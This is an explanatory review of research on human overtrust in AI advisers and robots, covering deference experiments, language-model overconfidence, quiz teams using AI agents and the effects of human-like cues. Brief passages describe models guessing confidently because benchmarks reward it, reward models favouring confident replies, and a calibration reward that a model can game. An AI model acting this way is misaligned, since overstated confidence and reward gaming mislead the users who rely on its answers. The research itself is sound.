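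In Study 2, the only experiment to measure confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who deferred to the robot in the drone task remained about as unsure as before, possibly because they had already chosen the opposite answer, while many people who couldn't picture the turtle had no answer of their own to compare with the model's. The model also wrote fluent sentences about the film, whereas the robot only gave a verdict.

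The unpaid conditions are weak evidence of trust, because a wrong answer cost nothing. Someone who thought the AI was probably wrong could still copy its answer in case it was right. In other conditions, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In Study 3, where participants saw a reminder of these terms at every question, 41% of responses without AI were "I don't know", compared with 8% with AI. Participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and the share of correct answers among those with AI rose from 11% to 16%. Even so, under the payment rule, the average participant with AI stood to lose about 36 cents, compared with about three cents for the average participant without it.

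Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. As with the aid in Skitka's flying task, following a model that is usually right can improve results overall despite its errors, but a researcher who selects only the questions it gets wrong will find that following it lowers accuracy. When the researchers put the same questions to three newer commercial models, all three failed on the vehicle question but often answered the others correctly, so the same deference to one of those models might well have raised accuracy. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore measures the effect of relying on an AI where it fails, not the average effect.

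The drop in "I don't know" answers probably generalises better, because people chose whether to answer without knowing if the advice was right. Nobody has yet tested whether the drop is as steep when the advice is usually correct, although a better record would presumably give people even less reason to hold back. Some of the drop may also reflect the scoring, since the researchers counted a tentative "green?" as an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, so confidence seems to rise even when the adviser is not wrong every time.

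### Why language models sound surer than they are

People could guard against a chatbot's errors much more easily if it sounded hesitant whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why it often doesn't. A language model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling and grammar this way because they follow patterns, but people's birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

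Behind this example is a theorem that connects writing true statements with recognising them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a falsehood. The misclassification rate is how often it would fail to tell valid statements from false ones in an even mixture of the two. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so the fraction in brackets is very small. δ measures a kind of miscalibration that the first stage of training tends to keep low. If the model does no better than chance at recognising a person's birthday, its misclassification rate is one half and the bound is close to 100%, which means it will nearly always state a false date.

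OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes the common belief that such errors are inevitable, since later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know the date. But the tests that developers use to compare models usually discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, and so select for models that guess.

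A large enough penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, and declined to answer if it judged its two replies inconsistent. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about the usual accuracy score would have rejected it.

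The models were still overconfident when the researchers included the scoring rule in each question. With penalties of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

The training that turns a model into a chatbot seems to make its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the models' answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap by 13.1, and formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7. For one of the larger models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the gap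 grew from about 10 points to 25 while accuracy barely changed.

One cause of chatbots' overconfidence may be how developers score replies during training. They often use a reward model, a second program that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct. A chatbot trained on such scores will tend to become overconfident.

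Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each language model an answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher on average when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. A user who wants to check a chatbot's reply would therefore probably get a better indication by pasting the answer in as their own suggestion than by asking "Are you sure?", at least for models like these.

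Researchers are trying to reduce models' overconfidence through training, but the rewards need careful design. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for both correct answers and accurate confidence may, if the rewards are badly balanced, learn to give a wrong answer with confidence close to zero, because that confidence is accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the narrow range of confidence levels that reasoning models start out with, which gives training little variety to work with. The proposed method first teaches the model to use a wider range, based on its own repeated attempts at each question, and it improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

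These measurements concern probabilities inside the model or ratings that researchers asked for, and most users see neither. They read an answer in ordinary prose, which may be stated as fact even if the model would rate it at 60% when asked.

A confident agent can also change how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect but did not remove it. This could also make people less reliable at weighing their own judgement against the next piece of advice, since doing so depends on knowing how likely they are to be right.

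### Stated confidence and persuasive explanations

A chatbot's reply usually combines an answer, a tone of certainty and some reasons, so it is hard to tell which persuaded the reader. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) partly separated these in *AI, Take the Wheel* by watching experienced quiz players work with AI agents. In two tournaments, 23 players formed nine teams and chose their AI teammates from a pool of 16. For some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw two AI agents' answers, each with a numerical confidence score and a written explanation, and discussed them before giving a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 such decisions.

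One of the researchers, who had quiz tournament experience, watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AI agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Teams were right 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge, compared with 52.3% when they relied on confidence scores.

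The players had good reason to ignore the agents' confidence scores. Different people had built the agents, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen, which was correct, and kept its answer.

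Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players more, and teams that saw them abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the players, while another with 80% confidence disagreed but cited the wording of the question. The players said they trusted the citation more, switched to the less confident agent's answer and were right. Unlike a confidence score, a citation gives people something to check.

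But players were not especially good at judging explanations. Gor and colleagues tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that an agent was right, and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a correct answer, but players' choices were more closely linked to superficial features, such as quotation marks and words repeated from the question. Only one of the leading features, whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question, predicted both. An explanation can therefore persuade people for bad reasons. Length may be one of them, since Steyvers and colleagues (cited by Koch) found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them to spot errors.

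This is only moderate evidence that explanations matter more than stated confidence. If the percentages cover all 1,440 decisions, players cited a confidence score only about 30 times, which is too few to say how well the scores served them. A high confidence score could also influence people who never mention it aloud. The scores and explanations were not assigned at random, so agents that wrote better explanations may have differed in other ways. An experiment that showed the same explanation with different confidence scores would be a better test.

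Teams in the tournaments also had to decide whether to let an AI agent act alone, before seeing its answer. In races to answer first, the agents could respond without permission, and a wrong answer ended the team's chance at the question. Teams could prevent this by muting an agent for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but in hindsight 73% of the decisions to mute came too late. Even people who handled an agent's suggestions well trusted it slightly too much to act alone.

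### When people discount the advice

Much of the older research on advice found instead that people usually give other people's advice too little weight. They move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's, when moving halfway would make them more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues cite this finding from a review by Bonaccio and Dalal, and regard the deference in their own experiments as a striking exception.

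The drone results may be less of an exception than they appear. Someone estimating a tower's height can move a third of the way towards an adviser's figure, but someone deciding whether a photograph showed enemies or civilians can only keep their answer or switch. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that the photograph showed enemies, and the robot says it showed civilians. If the student moves a third of the way towards certainty that the robot is right, the 60% falls to 40% and the student switches. By the same calculation, anyone less than 75% sure would switch. A reversal rate of 58% could therefore come from people who gave the robot's opinion less weight than their own. Their trust would still be excessive, because the robot's advice was random and deserved no weight.

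The quiz players provide clearer evidence of resistance. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%. These players had years of practice at judging what they knew, and they could discuss the advice with teammates and see how well their AI agents were doing as the games went on. When they had no answer or little confidence in their own, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, so they were not rejecting AI advice on principle.

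Teams were much more stubborn when an agent supported their view. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be right, but a team also has a reasonable case for keeping its answer when one agent agrees and the other disagrees, especially if it can't tell which agent is better.

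Self-confidence can protect people from bad advice, but it can also lead them to dismiss good advice when it doesn't match what they actually know. Koch describes an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on an AI too little. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those with more confidence in their own abilities reported examining AI output more critically.

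Even the experts yielded more often when they were outnumbered. When both AI agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. Two agents that agree are usually better evidence than one, but language models can share the same mistakes, and a team that treats their answers as independent will then trust them too much.

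## What a human-like form, voice or physical body adds

Players in the quiz tournaments received only answers, confidence scores and explanations from the AI agents. A robot gives people more to react to, because it can stand beside them, look somewhat like a person, speak, and turn its head towards them when they talk. Earlier results are mixed on how much this matters. At UC Merced, more people followed the humanoid guide than the non-humanoid one, but in the drone simulation a physical robot influenced people about as much as a projected one. Robots usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the most useful experiments change only one cue.

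### Why human-like cues might affect trust

People may trust human-like agents out of social habit. In 1994, Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply social norms and expectations to computers that behave in human-like ways, an idea known as "computers are social actors". Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) explain in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a review of research on human-likeness and trust, that human-like features make an agent feel familiar and reduce the effort of dealing with it. Someone can follow a robot out of habit without having any opinion about how well it works.

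Human-like cues can also change what people believe about an agent. If a robot nods at the right moments, people may conclude that it has followed the conversation and is therefore probably intelligent enough for other tasks, such as reading a map. If it seems pleased when they succeed, they may also infer that it means well. Ratings can help to distinguish these explanations. People who infer intelligence should rate the robot as more competent, and people who infer goodwill should rate it as warmer. Habit could change what people do without changing either rating.

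*Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) describes an opposing view, that making an agent more human-like reduces trust in it because people trust computers more than they trust other people. One participant in the paper's experiment preferred a plain speaker to a robot with a face because "everyone trusts computers".

In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) recruited 258 people online in Japan to do mental arithmetic or identify the emotions in photographs of faces. Before giving their own answer, each person saw a partner's answer and a picture that presented the partner as an AI, a human or a social robot. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Before the arithmetic began, people trusted the partner more when it was presented as an AI than as a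 human. Across both tasks, they also trusted the AI more during the first 12 problems, but their trust in it fell further than their trust in the human when the errors started.

Trust in the robot fell between trust in the AI and trust in the human. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that human-like features might therefore limit both overtrust and the loss of trust after an error. However, the only significant differences they report are between the AI and the human. With 26 people per group in the analysis, trust in the robot could easily be the same as trust in either of them. The robot was also just a picture, which limits what the experiment can show about the effect of a robot's body. It is better evidence that people expect more of a machine than of a person at arithmetic.

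### Physical presence

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a video screen. People greeted and cooperated with both, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request from the robot in the room.

Greeting a robot takes almost no effort, so people will greet nearly any version of it. An unusual request is a better test because it gives them a reason to hesitate. People who comply may find it harder to refuse somebody in front of them than somebody on a screen, and don't necessarily believe that the robot has a good reason for asking. Since the robot was the same in person and on screen, this looks more like social habit than a judgment about its intelligence.

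*The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive and were seen more positively when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. People responded to a filmed robot much as they did to an animated character. The benefit therefore seems to come from the robot sharing the user's surroundings, and having a physical body somewhere else seems to add little. The survey counted how many results pointed in each direction, so it can't show how large the benefit is on average.

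The drone simulation found no such benefit, possibly because it involved a different kind of compliance. A robot standing next to someone makes its request harder to refuse, but its presence is no evidence that it has identified a photograph correctly. If this explanation is right, presence should matter more for robots that ask people to do things, such as the one at the Harvard dormitories, than for robots that only give opinions.

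Robb and colleagues asked 31 participants, almost all of them students, to manage a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform by directing two drones and two wheeled robots within a time limit. A spoken assistant reported what was happening and asked for decisions, and a hidden experimenter chose its replies. In one session the voice came from a Google Home smart speaker, and in the other the same voice came from Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it. Everyone used both for about four minutes each. Furhat looked at the participant when it spoke and at the display when its robots were working. It also looked afraid when the alarm went off and happy if the fire was out in time.

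On a trust scale from 0 to 100, the robot head averaged 83.55 and the speaker 83.02. Each person rated both assistants, which makes this null result more informative than many. The published statistics imply that the true difference is probably between about 2 points in the speaker's favour and 3 or 4 in the robot's, so a face and eye movements had at most a small effect on rated trust.

When Robb and colleagues asked people which assistant they would trust more in an emergency, 17 chose the robot, 7 the speaker and 7 neither. They report a significant preference for the robot (p = 0.04), but their test compared the answers with an equal three-way split. If the 24 people who chose one of the two had been equally likely to choose either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

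Robb and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison may bring out preferences that separate ratings miss, or that trust in an emergency is narrower than trust in general. People comparing two assistants may also look for a difference and then find reasons for it. The two assistants differed only in the face and its movements, but one participant thought the robot was more responsive and gave more relevant information, while another thought the speaker was faster and understood instructions better.

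Participants answered the robot's requests for decisions slightly faster than the speaker's (a median of 4.4 seconds versus 5.0) and looked at the robot far more. This suggests that the robot engaged them, but the assistant never gave bad advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether the robot's face would have made anyone follow bad advice.

The speaker and the robot head both sat beside the display, so they were equally present physically. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Bainbridge and colleagues, who varied whether the robot was in the room but not how it looked. People may comply more with an agent in the room than with one on a screen, even if giving the agent a face adds little.

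### Human-like appearance

Designers often make robots look human in the hope that people will trust them. Looking human seems to make robots more likable, within limits. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, examined how much people liked robots that they found more or less human-like. From low to medium levels of human-likeness, people preferred the more human-like robots. The studies included too few highly human-like robots to show whether this preference continues at higher levels.

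In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to a figure as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost but not quite human and becomes eerie. He thought they would warm to it again if it became practically indistinguishable from a person. Researchers call the drop in liking the uncanny valley. Evidence for it is mixed, and some eerie figures may disturb people for other reasons, such as looking ill or dead.

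Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that looked at both the uncanny valley and some form of trust. Of these, 41 tested whether one affected the other. In the table, "conditional or indirect" means the effect depended on something else, such as the user's age or the robot's job, or worked through another factor. Some studies reported more than one kind of effect.

| What the studies measured | Studies that tested the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
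|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust itself | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgements, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as following advice or using the agent again | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

Studies that measured trust found a direct effect about twice as often as studies that measured what people intended to do. People who say they distrust an eerie face may still be willing to take its advice. These counts are only a rough guide, because they give small studies the same weight as large ones and because Alipour and colleagues accepted each research team's interpretation of its own results.

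They consider the strongest study to be an experiment by Mathur and Reichling, in which people saw a picture of a robot's face and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to it. The amounts followed roughly the same curve as ratings of how likable the faces were, with a dip for faces that were nearly human. The experiment measured a decision rather than an opinion, but people had only the face to judge by, which is much less information than a user gets from watching a robot work for ten minutes.

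The dip in trust also varies with the robot's job and the person looking at it. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly human-like robots, which they presented as tutors or hotel receptionists. Eeriness reduced trust in the tutors less than in the receptionists, perhaps because people cared more about whether a tutor knew the subject. In a survey of 255 people by Tu and colleagues, young and middle-aged adults trusted nearly human faces less, but adults over 60 trusted faces more the more human they looked.

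An eerie appearance would be poor protection against overtrust, because unease about a face has nothing to do with whether the agent is right. It would put people off good advice as well as bad. The unease may also fade. Paetzel and Castellano had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot that had an unsettling face. Their unease fell as soon as the robot had introduced itself, and they thought it was more competent after playing.

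Only seven of the 53 studies measured behaviour, and 42 relied entirely on pictures, videos or other recorded material. None measured trust by what people did while interacting with a live agent. The studies therefore provide a lot of evidence about first impressions of human-like agents but very little about whether people follow them when they are wrong. The difference between the two guide robots at UC Merced is more relevant to that question, although those robots may have differed in more than appearance.

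### Voice and conversational manner

There is less evidence on voice. Only two of the studies in Alipour and colleagues' review used sound alone. They cite work by Kühne and colleagues in which the most human-like speech did not consistently make people uneasy or less trusting. Robb and colleagues describe an experiment from about two decades earlier that compared four ways of giving advice on using a website: text, audio, a cartoon character and lifelike video. People found all four about equally trustworthy.

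How an agent talks may matter more than what its voice sounds like. In another experiment that Robb and colleagues describe, a virtual agent either made small talk or kept to the task. Averaged across all users, small talk made no difference to trust, but extroverts trusted the agent more when it chatted, while introverts were unaffected.

In an experiment with a virtual doctor, Dai and MacDorman varied bedside manner and appearance separately. They showed 441 people a consultation with a doctor whose manner was either good (a friendly tone, empathy and eye contact) or poor. The doctor appeared in one of five forms, from a cartoon to a real person. People found the 3D-animated versions eerier, but this did not significantly affect how competent they thought the doctor was or whether they intended to follow the advice.

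People found the friendlier doctor warmer, thought the warmer doctor more competent, and were more willing to follow advice from a doctor they considered competent. So they inferred goodwill from the doctor's manner, and ability from goodwill. This can lead to overtrust, because a doctor's kindness is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. The risk may be greater with a virtual doctor than with a human one, because a developer can give the same bedside manner to a good medical system and a bad one. However, the study measured only what people said they would do, and many patients who intend to follow medical advice don't.

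Making a robot seem more intelligent does not always make people trust it more. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, some participants worked with a version of Pepper, a humanoid robot, that talked aloud to itself and explained what it was doing. They rated it as more animated and intelligent than other participants rated a version that did not think aloud, but trust rose by the end of the session with both versions. All the participants were meeting Pepper for the first time, and their excitement might have hidden a small effect on trust. Nothing bad could happen to them if the robot was wrong, so they also had little reason to consider whether they trusted it.

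### Signs of attention

People may also judge a robot by how attentive it is to them. In earlier work by Manor and colleagues, one version of a robot resembling a desk lamp looked at people and leaned towards them while they talked about their plans for the future. People who met this version trusted the robot's abilities more, and some said its attentiveness made it seem capable of complex tasks, although they had never seen it perform any.

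Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested whether attention could make up for poor performance. Eighty undergraduates each took turns with a robot dog to search for ten cubes hidden in a yard 30 metres across. The cubes carried symbols, but only five were relevant to decoding a two-word message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, and students knew that it was still in training and might make mistakes.

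The competent dog found relevant cubes, while the incompetent dog found only one relevant cube and otherwise came back with nothing or with useless symbols. Whether the dog was competent or not, half of the students had an attentive one. It followed them when it was their turn, did a "happy dance" when they found a relevant cube, and shook and lowered its head when they found an irrelevant one. The inattentive dog kept its distance and ignored what they found.

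Afterwards, each student did nine puzzles that involved picking the missing shape in a pattern. The dog walked to its recommended answer before the student chose. It got the easy puzzles right but gave wrong answers to five of the harder ones. Manor and colleagues measured over-reliance directly by counting how often students chose the dog's wrong answers.

Students followed the attentive but incompetent dog's wrong answers about as often as they followed the competent dogs' wrong answers, and followed the inattentive, incompetent dog less. Their ratings of how far they could rely on the dog's abilities showed the same pattern much more strongly. If each group had 20 students, the published statistics imply that attention raised trust in the incompetent dog by about two standard deviations, a very large effect, but in the competent dog by only about half a standard deviation. Competence made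 a large difference when the dog was inattentive, but practically none when it was attentive.

The behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings. The key comparison, between the two incompetent dogs, only just reached p = 0.05, and the size of the difference is very uncertain because each group had about 20 students. The experiment is still useful because few others on human-like cues have measured whether people follow a robot when it is wrong, and because the puzzles had correct answers that students could have worked out for themselves.

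Manor and colleagues attribute the effect to emotion. In interviews about the incompetent dog, 68% of students expressed high trust in its abilities when it was attentive, compared with 30% when it was inattentive. Some felt the dog cared about them, and others sympathised with its mistakes. One said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time."

But the attentive dog's behaviour also told students something about its abilities. It danced at relevant cubes and shook its head at irrelevant ones, so it seemed to recognise which symbols belonged to the code. A student could reasonably conclude that it understood the task but was bad at finding cubes. Testing a dog that followed people closely but danced at random would show whether attentiveness alone is enough to gain trust. Even if the attentive dog understood the code, students had little reason to trust it on the puzzles, which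 were unrelated to the code. The competent dogs' success at finding cubes was also no evidence that they could complete a visual pattern.

Manor and colleagues suggest applying their finding in warehouses, where a robotic arm could lean and gesture towards a worker to preserve trust despite occasional errors. This might help if the worker would otherwise stop using a reliable machine after one error. But if the arm is unreliable, its errors are the worker's best warning, and friendly gestures would make them easier to ignore.

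### When an expressive robot starts making mistakes

An experiment published in *Science Robotics* in 2026 seems to point the other way. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that 50 healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured, nodded, and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met one that spoke the same lines but stayed still and gave no such signals.

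Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of casual conversation about topics such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings and could change the order after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two sessions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical arguments, interrupted him, and asked him to repeat himself.

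The researchers asked about trust after each session and counted how often the men changed their minds to match Pepper's suggestions. They also measured activity at the front of the brain with a light-based sensor on the forehead, and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding.

Accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in the expressive robot fell "faster and more dramatically" than trust in the motionless one. Despite its title, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), says that errors damaged trust and reduced the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains responded. Drexel also reports that trust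 in both versions fell sharply, and that the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half.

The researchers' own account is more credible, particularly since Drexel's detailed description agrees with it. The robots seem to have differed in how closely trust and behaviour were linked. With the expressive robot, men who lost more trust also took less of its advice. With the motionless robot, trust and influence both fell, but the two drops were only weakly related. This is compatible with Drexel's statement that only the expressive robot's loss of trust affected behaviour. It doesn't mean that the expressive robot lost more trust or influence overall.

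When the expressive robot made mistakes, activity rose in two regions of the men's brains, one that responds to broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less influence. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the men treated an expressive robot's errors as a social offence but a motionless robot's as a technical fault.

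That conclusion is plausible but still uncertain. The evidence linking brain to behaviour came from exploratory analyses of about 25 men per group. Correlations in samples of that size vary a lot by chance, so a link that appears in only one group might be present in both. The mistakes also always came in the third session, so some of the change in oxytocin could reflect the passage of time. A third group with three error-free sessions would help rule this out. The participants were all young men and met only one design of robot.

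The men's reaction was also fairly sensible. There is no correct ranking of five paintings, so taking Pepper's advice in the early sessions wasn't clearly a mistake. Once Pepper began to argue illogically, they had good reason to stop listening, and they did so with both versions. Losing trust in a robot that has become unreliable is the opposite of overtrust. If expressiveness does make people act more consistently on their loss of trust, it might help them rely on a robot appropriately.

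Drexel's summary, that no amount of charm could make up for the robot's mistakes, seems to conflict with the result for the attentive dog, which kept people's trust despite repeated failures. The type of mistake may explain the difference. The dog failed at searching but remained a good companion. Pepper interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves, which undermined the impression of attentive listening that its nods and eye contact had created. The dog also searched badly from the start, while Pepper's mistakes came after two good sessions. An expressive Pepper that stayed polite but gave poor advice would be a fairer comparison with the dog.

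### Reliance, liking and trust that is easy to lose

People can report more trust in an agent without relying on it more. In an experiment described by Alipour and colleagues, Kulms and Kopp presented an adviser as a computer, a virtual character or a human. People tended to report more trust when the adviser seemed more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. Which agents people like or say they trust is therefore weak evidence of which ones they will rely on too much.

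The evidence for increasing over-reliance is strongest for attentiveness, because students copied more of the attentive dog's wrong answers. This evidence comes from one experiment, and the dog's apparent understanding of the code may have contributed. Physical presence makes people more likely to do as a robot asks, but there is little evidence that it makes them believe its opinions. A humanoid body seems to have made people more likely to follow a robot in the UC Merced emergencies, but in the drone simulation a more human-like robot was hardly more persuasive.

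A moderately human-like appearance mainly makes people like a robot more. In the offshore simulation, an expressive face had little effect on rated trust. Thinking aloud made the robot Pepper seem more intelligent but did not increase people's trust in it. A warm bedside manner probably has a larger effect, since it raised people's intention to follow medical advice, although participants in that experiment did not have to decide whether to take the medicine.

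Eye contact, nods and gestures are the cues most likely to make trust easier to lose, but only if the robot later behaves badly towards the person. The Pepper experiment doesn't show that these cues make the loss larger. A robot that stays attentive and friendly while getting the job wrong is more worrying for users, because its manner doesn't reveal the mistake.

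## How users learn from an agent's successes and errors

People can usually learn more about an agent from its results than from its manner, but they have to see those results and judge whether success at one task predicts success at the next. Overtrust can develop when an agent succeeds many times on easy tasks, or when nobody notices its errors.

### Where trust starts

People trust an agent to some degree before it has done anything for them, partly because of their general attitude to machines. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 American adults, before they had seen an AI assistant attempt a task, how likely it was to be right. Their estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also thought the assistant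 was more likely to be right.

People often expect a machine to do better than they would. In one experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had seen no results rated their confidence in a statistical model's forecasts at 3.75 out of 5, and their confidence in their own at 2.92. They started out with more confidence in the model, but their rating doesn't suggest they thought it never erred.

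Reputation and demonstrations also affect how much users trust an agent. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) mentions a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car while paying little attention to the traffic. The company's advertising had led him to believe that his car could drive itself. Other customers in China said that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel when demonstrating the car. Such a demonstration shows that the car can steer itself on one road for a few minutes, which is weak evidence of how it will respond to a parked car.

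### A rule for updating trust

Psychologists often describe learning from results with a simple formula called the delta rule:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

Trust here means the user's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the agent will be right next time. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, determines how far each outcome moves the estimate.

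Suppose a user starts with trust of 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.2. The first success raises trust to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table shows how this user's trust changes over ten successes and then a failure.

| Event | Trust before | Change | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Second success | 0.60 | +0.08 | 0.68 |
| Third success | 0.68 | +0.06 | 0.74 |
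| Tenth success | 0.93 | +0.01 | 0.95 |
| Failure | 0.95 | −0.19 | 0.76 |

The user now needs seven more successes to get back to 0.95. People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. The rule produces this pattern even with the same learning rate for successes and failures, because when trust is already high, a failure is much more surprising than another success.

Under this rule, a long run of successes on easy requests can also leave a user unprepared for unusual ones. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time on routine requests but only 40% of the time on unusual ones. After 20 routine successes, the user's trust is 0.99. It is still that high when the user makes the first unusual request, and it falls only after the agent makes a mistake.

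Unnoticed errors also raise trust, because the user counts them as successes. If an agent is right 80% of the time and the user notices only half of its errors, the user will come to trust it as if it were right about 90% of the time.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared the delta rule with seven alternatives, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one.

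In seven of the eight experimental conditions, the best model applied the rule twice in parallel, once with a slow learning rate (0.01 to 0.04 on average) and once with a fast one (0.11 to 0.44). This model uses the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, and then it switches to the fast one. With the average values for one group of students, 20 successes in a row would bring trust to 0.88. A failure would then lower it only to 0.85, but an immediate second failure would lower it to 0.42. People may dismiss one error as a fluke but take two in a row as a sign that something has changed.

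Individuals differed widely around these averages. Among students for whom one model clearly fitted best, a model in which trust never changes fitted 7% to 47% best, depending on the condition.

If an agent's reliability never changed, an ideal learner would use the same rule but lower the learning rate over time, since the hundredth result should change the learner's estimate less than the second. That model was the best fit for very few students. Keeping the learning rate high makes sense if the agent might change, for example after a software update, but it also makes people forget old errors quickly.

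### The pet-feeding robot

Ullrich and colleagues studied how trust grows over a long run of successes. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine going on a 28-day safari and leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Beforehand, each participant watched a video of the robot either preparing the food correctly or failing, and read either positive or negative customer reviews.

On each day of the trip, participants chose between a jungle excursion, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull car journey to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. They had to check to find out whether the robot had fed the cat. They knew the cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, but in the fourth it failed on three days in a row.

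| Average | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
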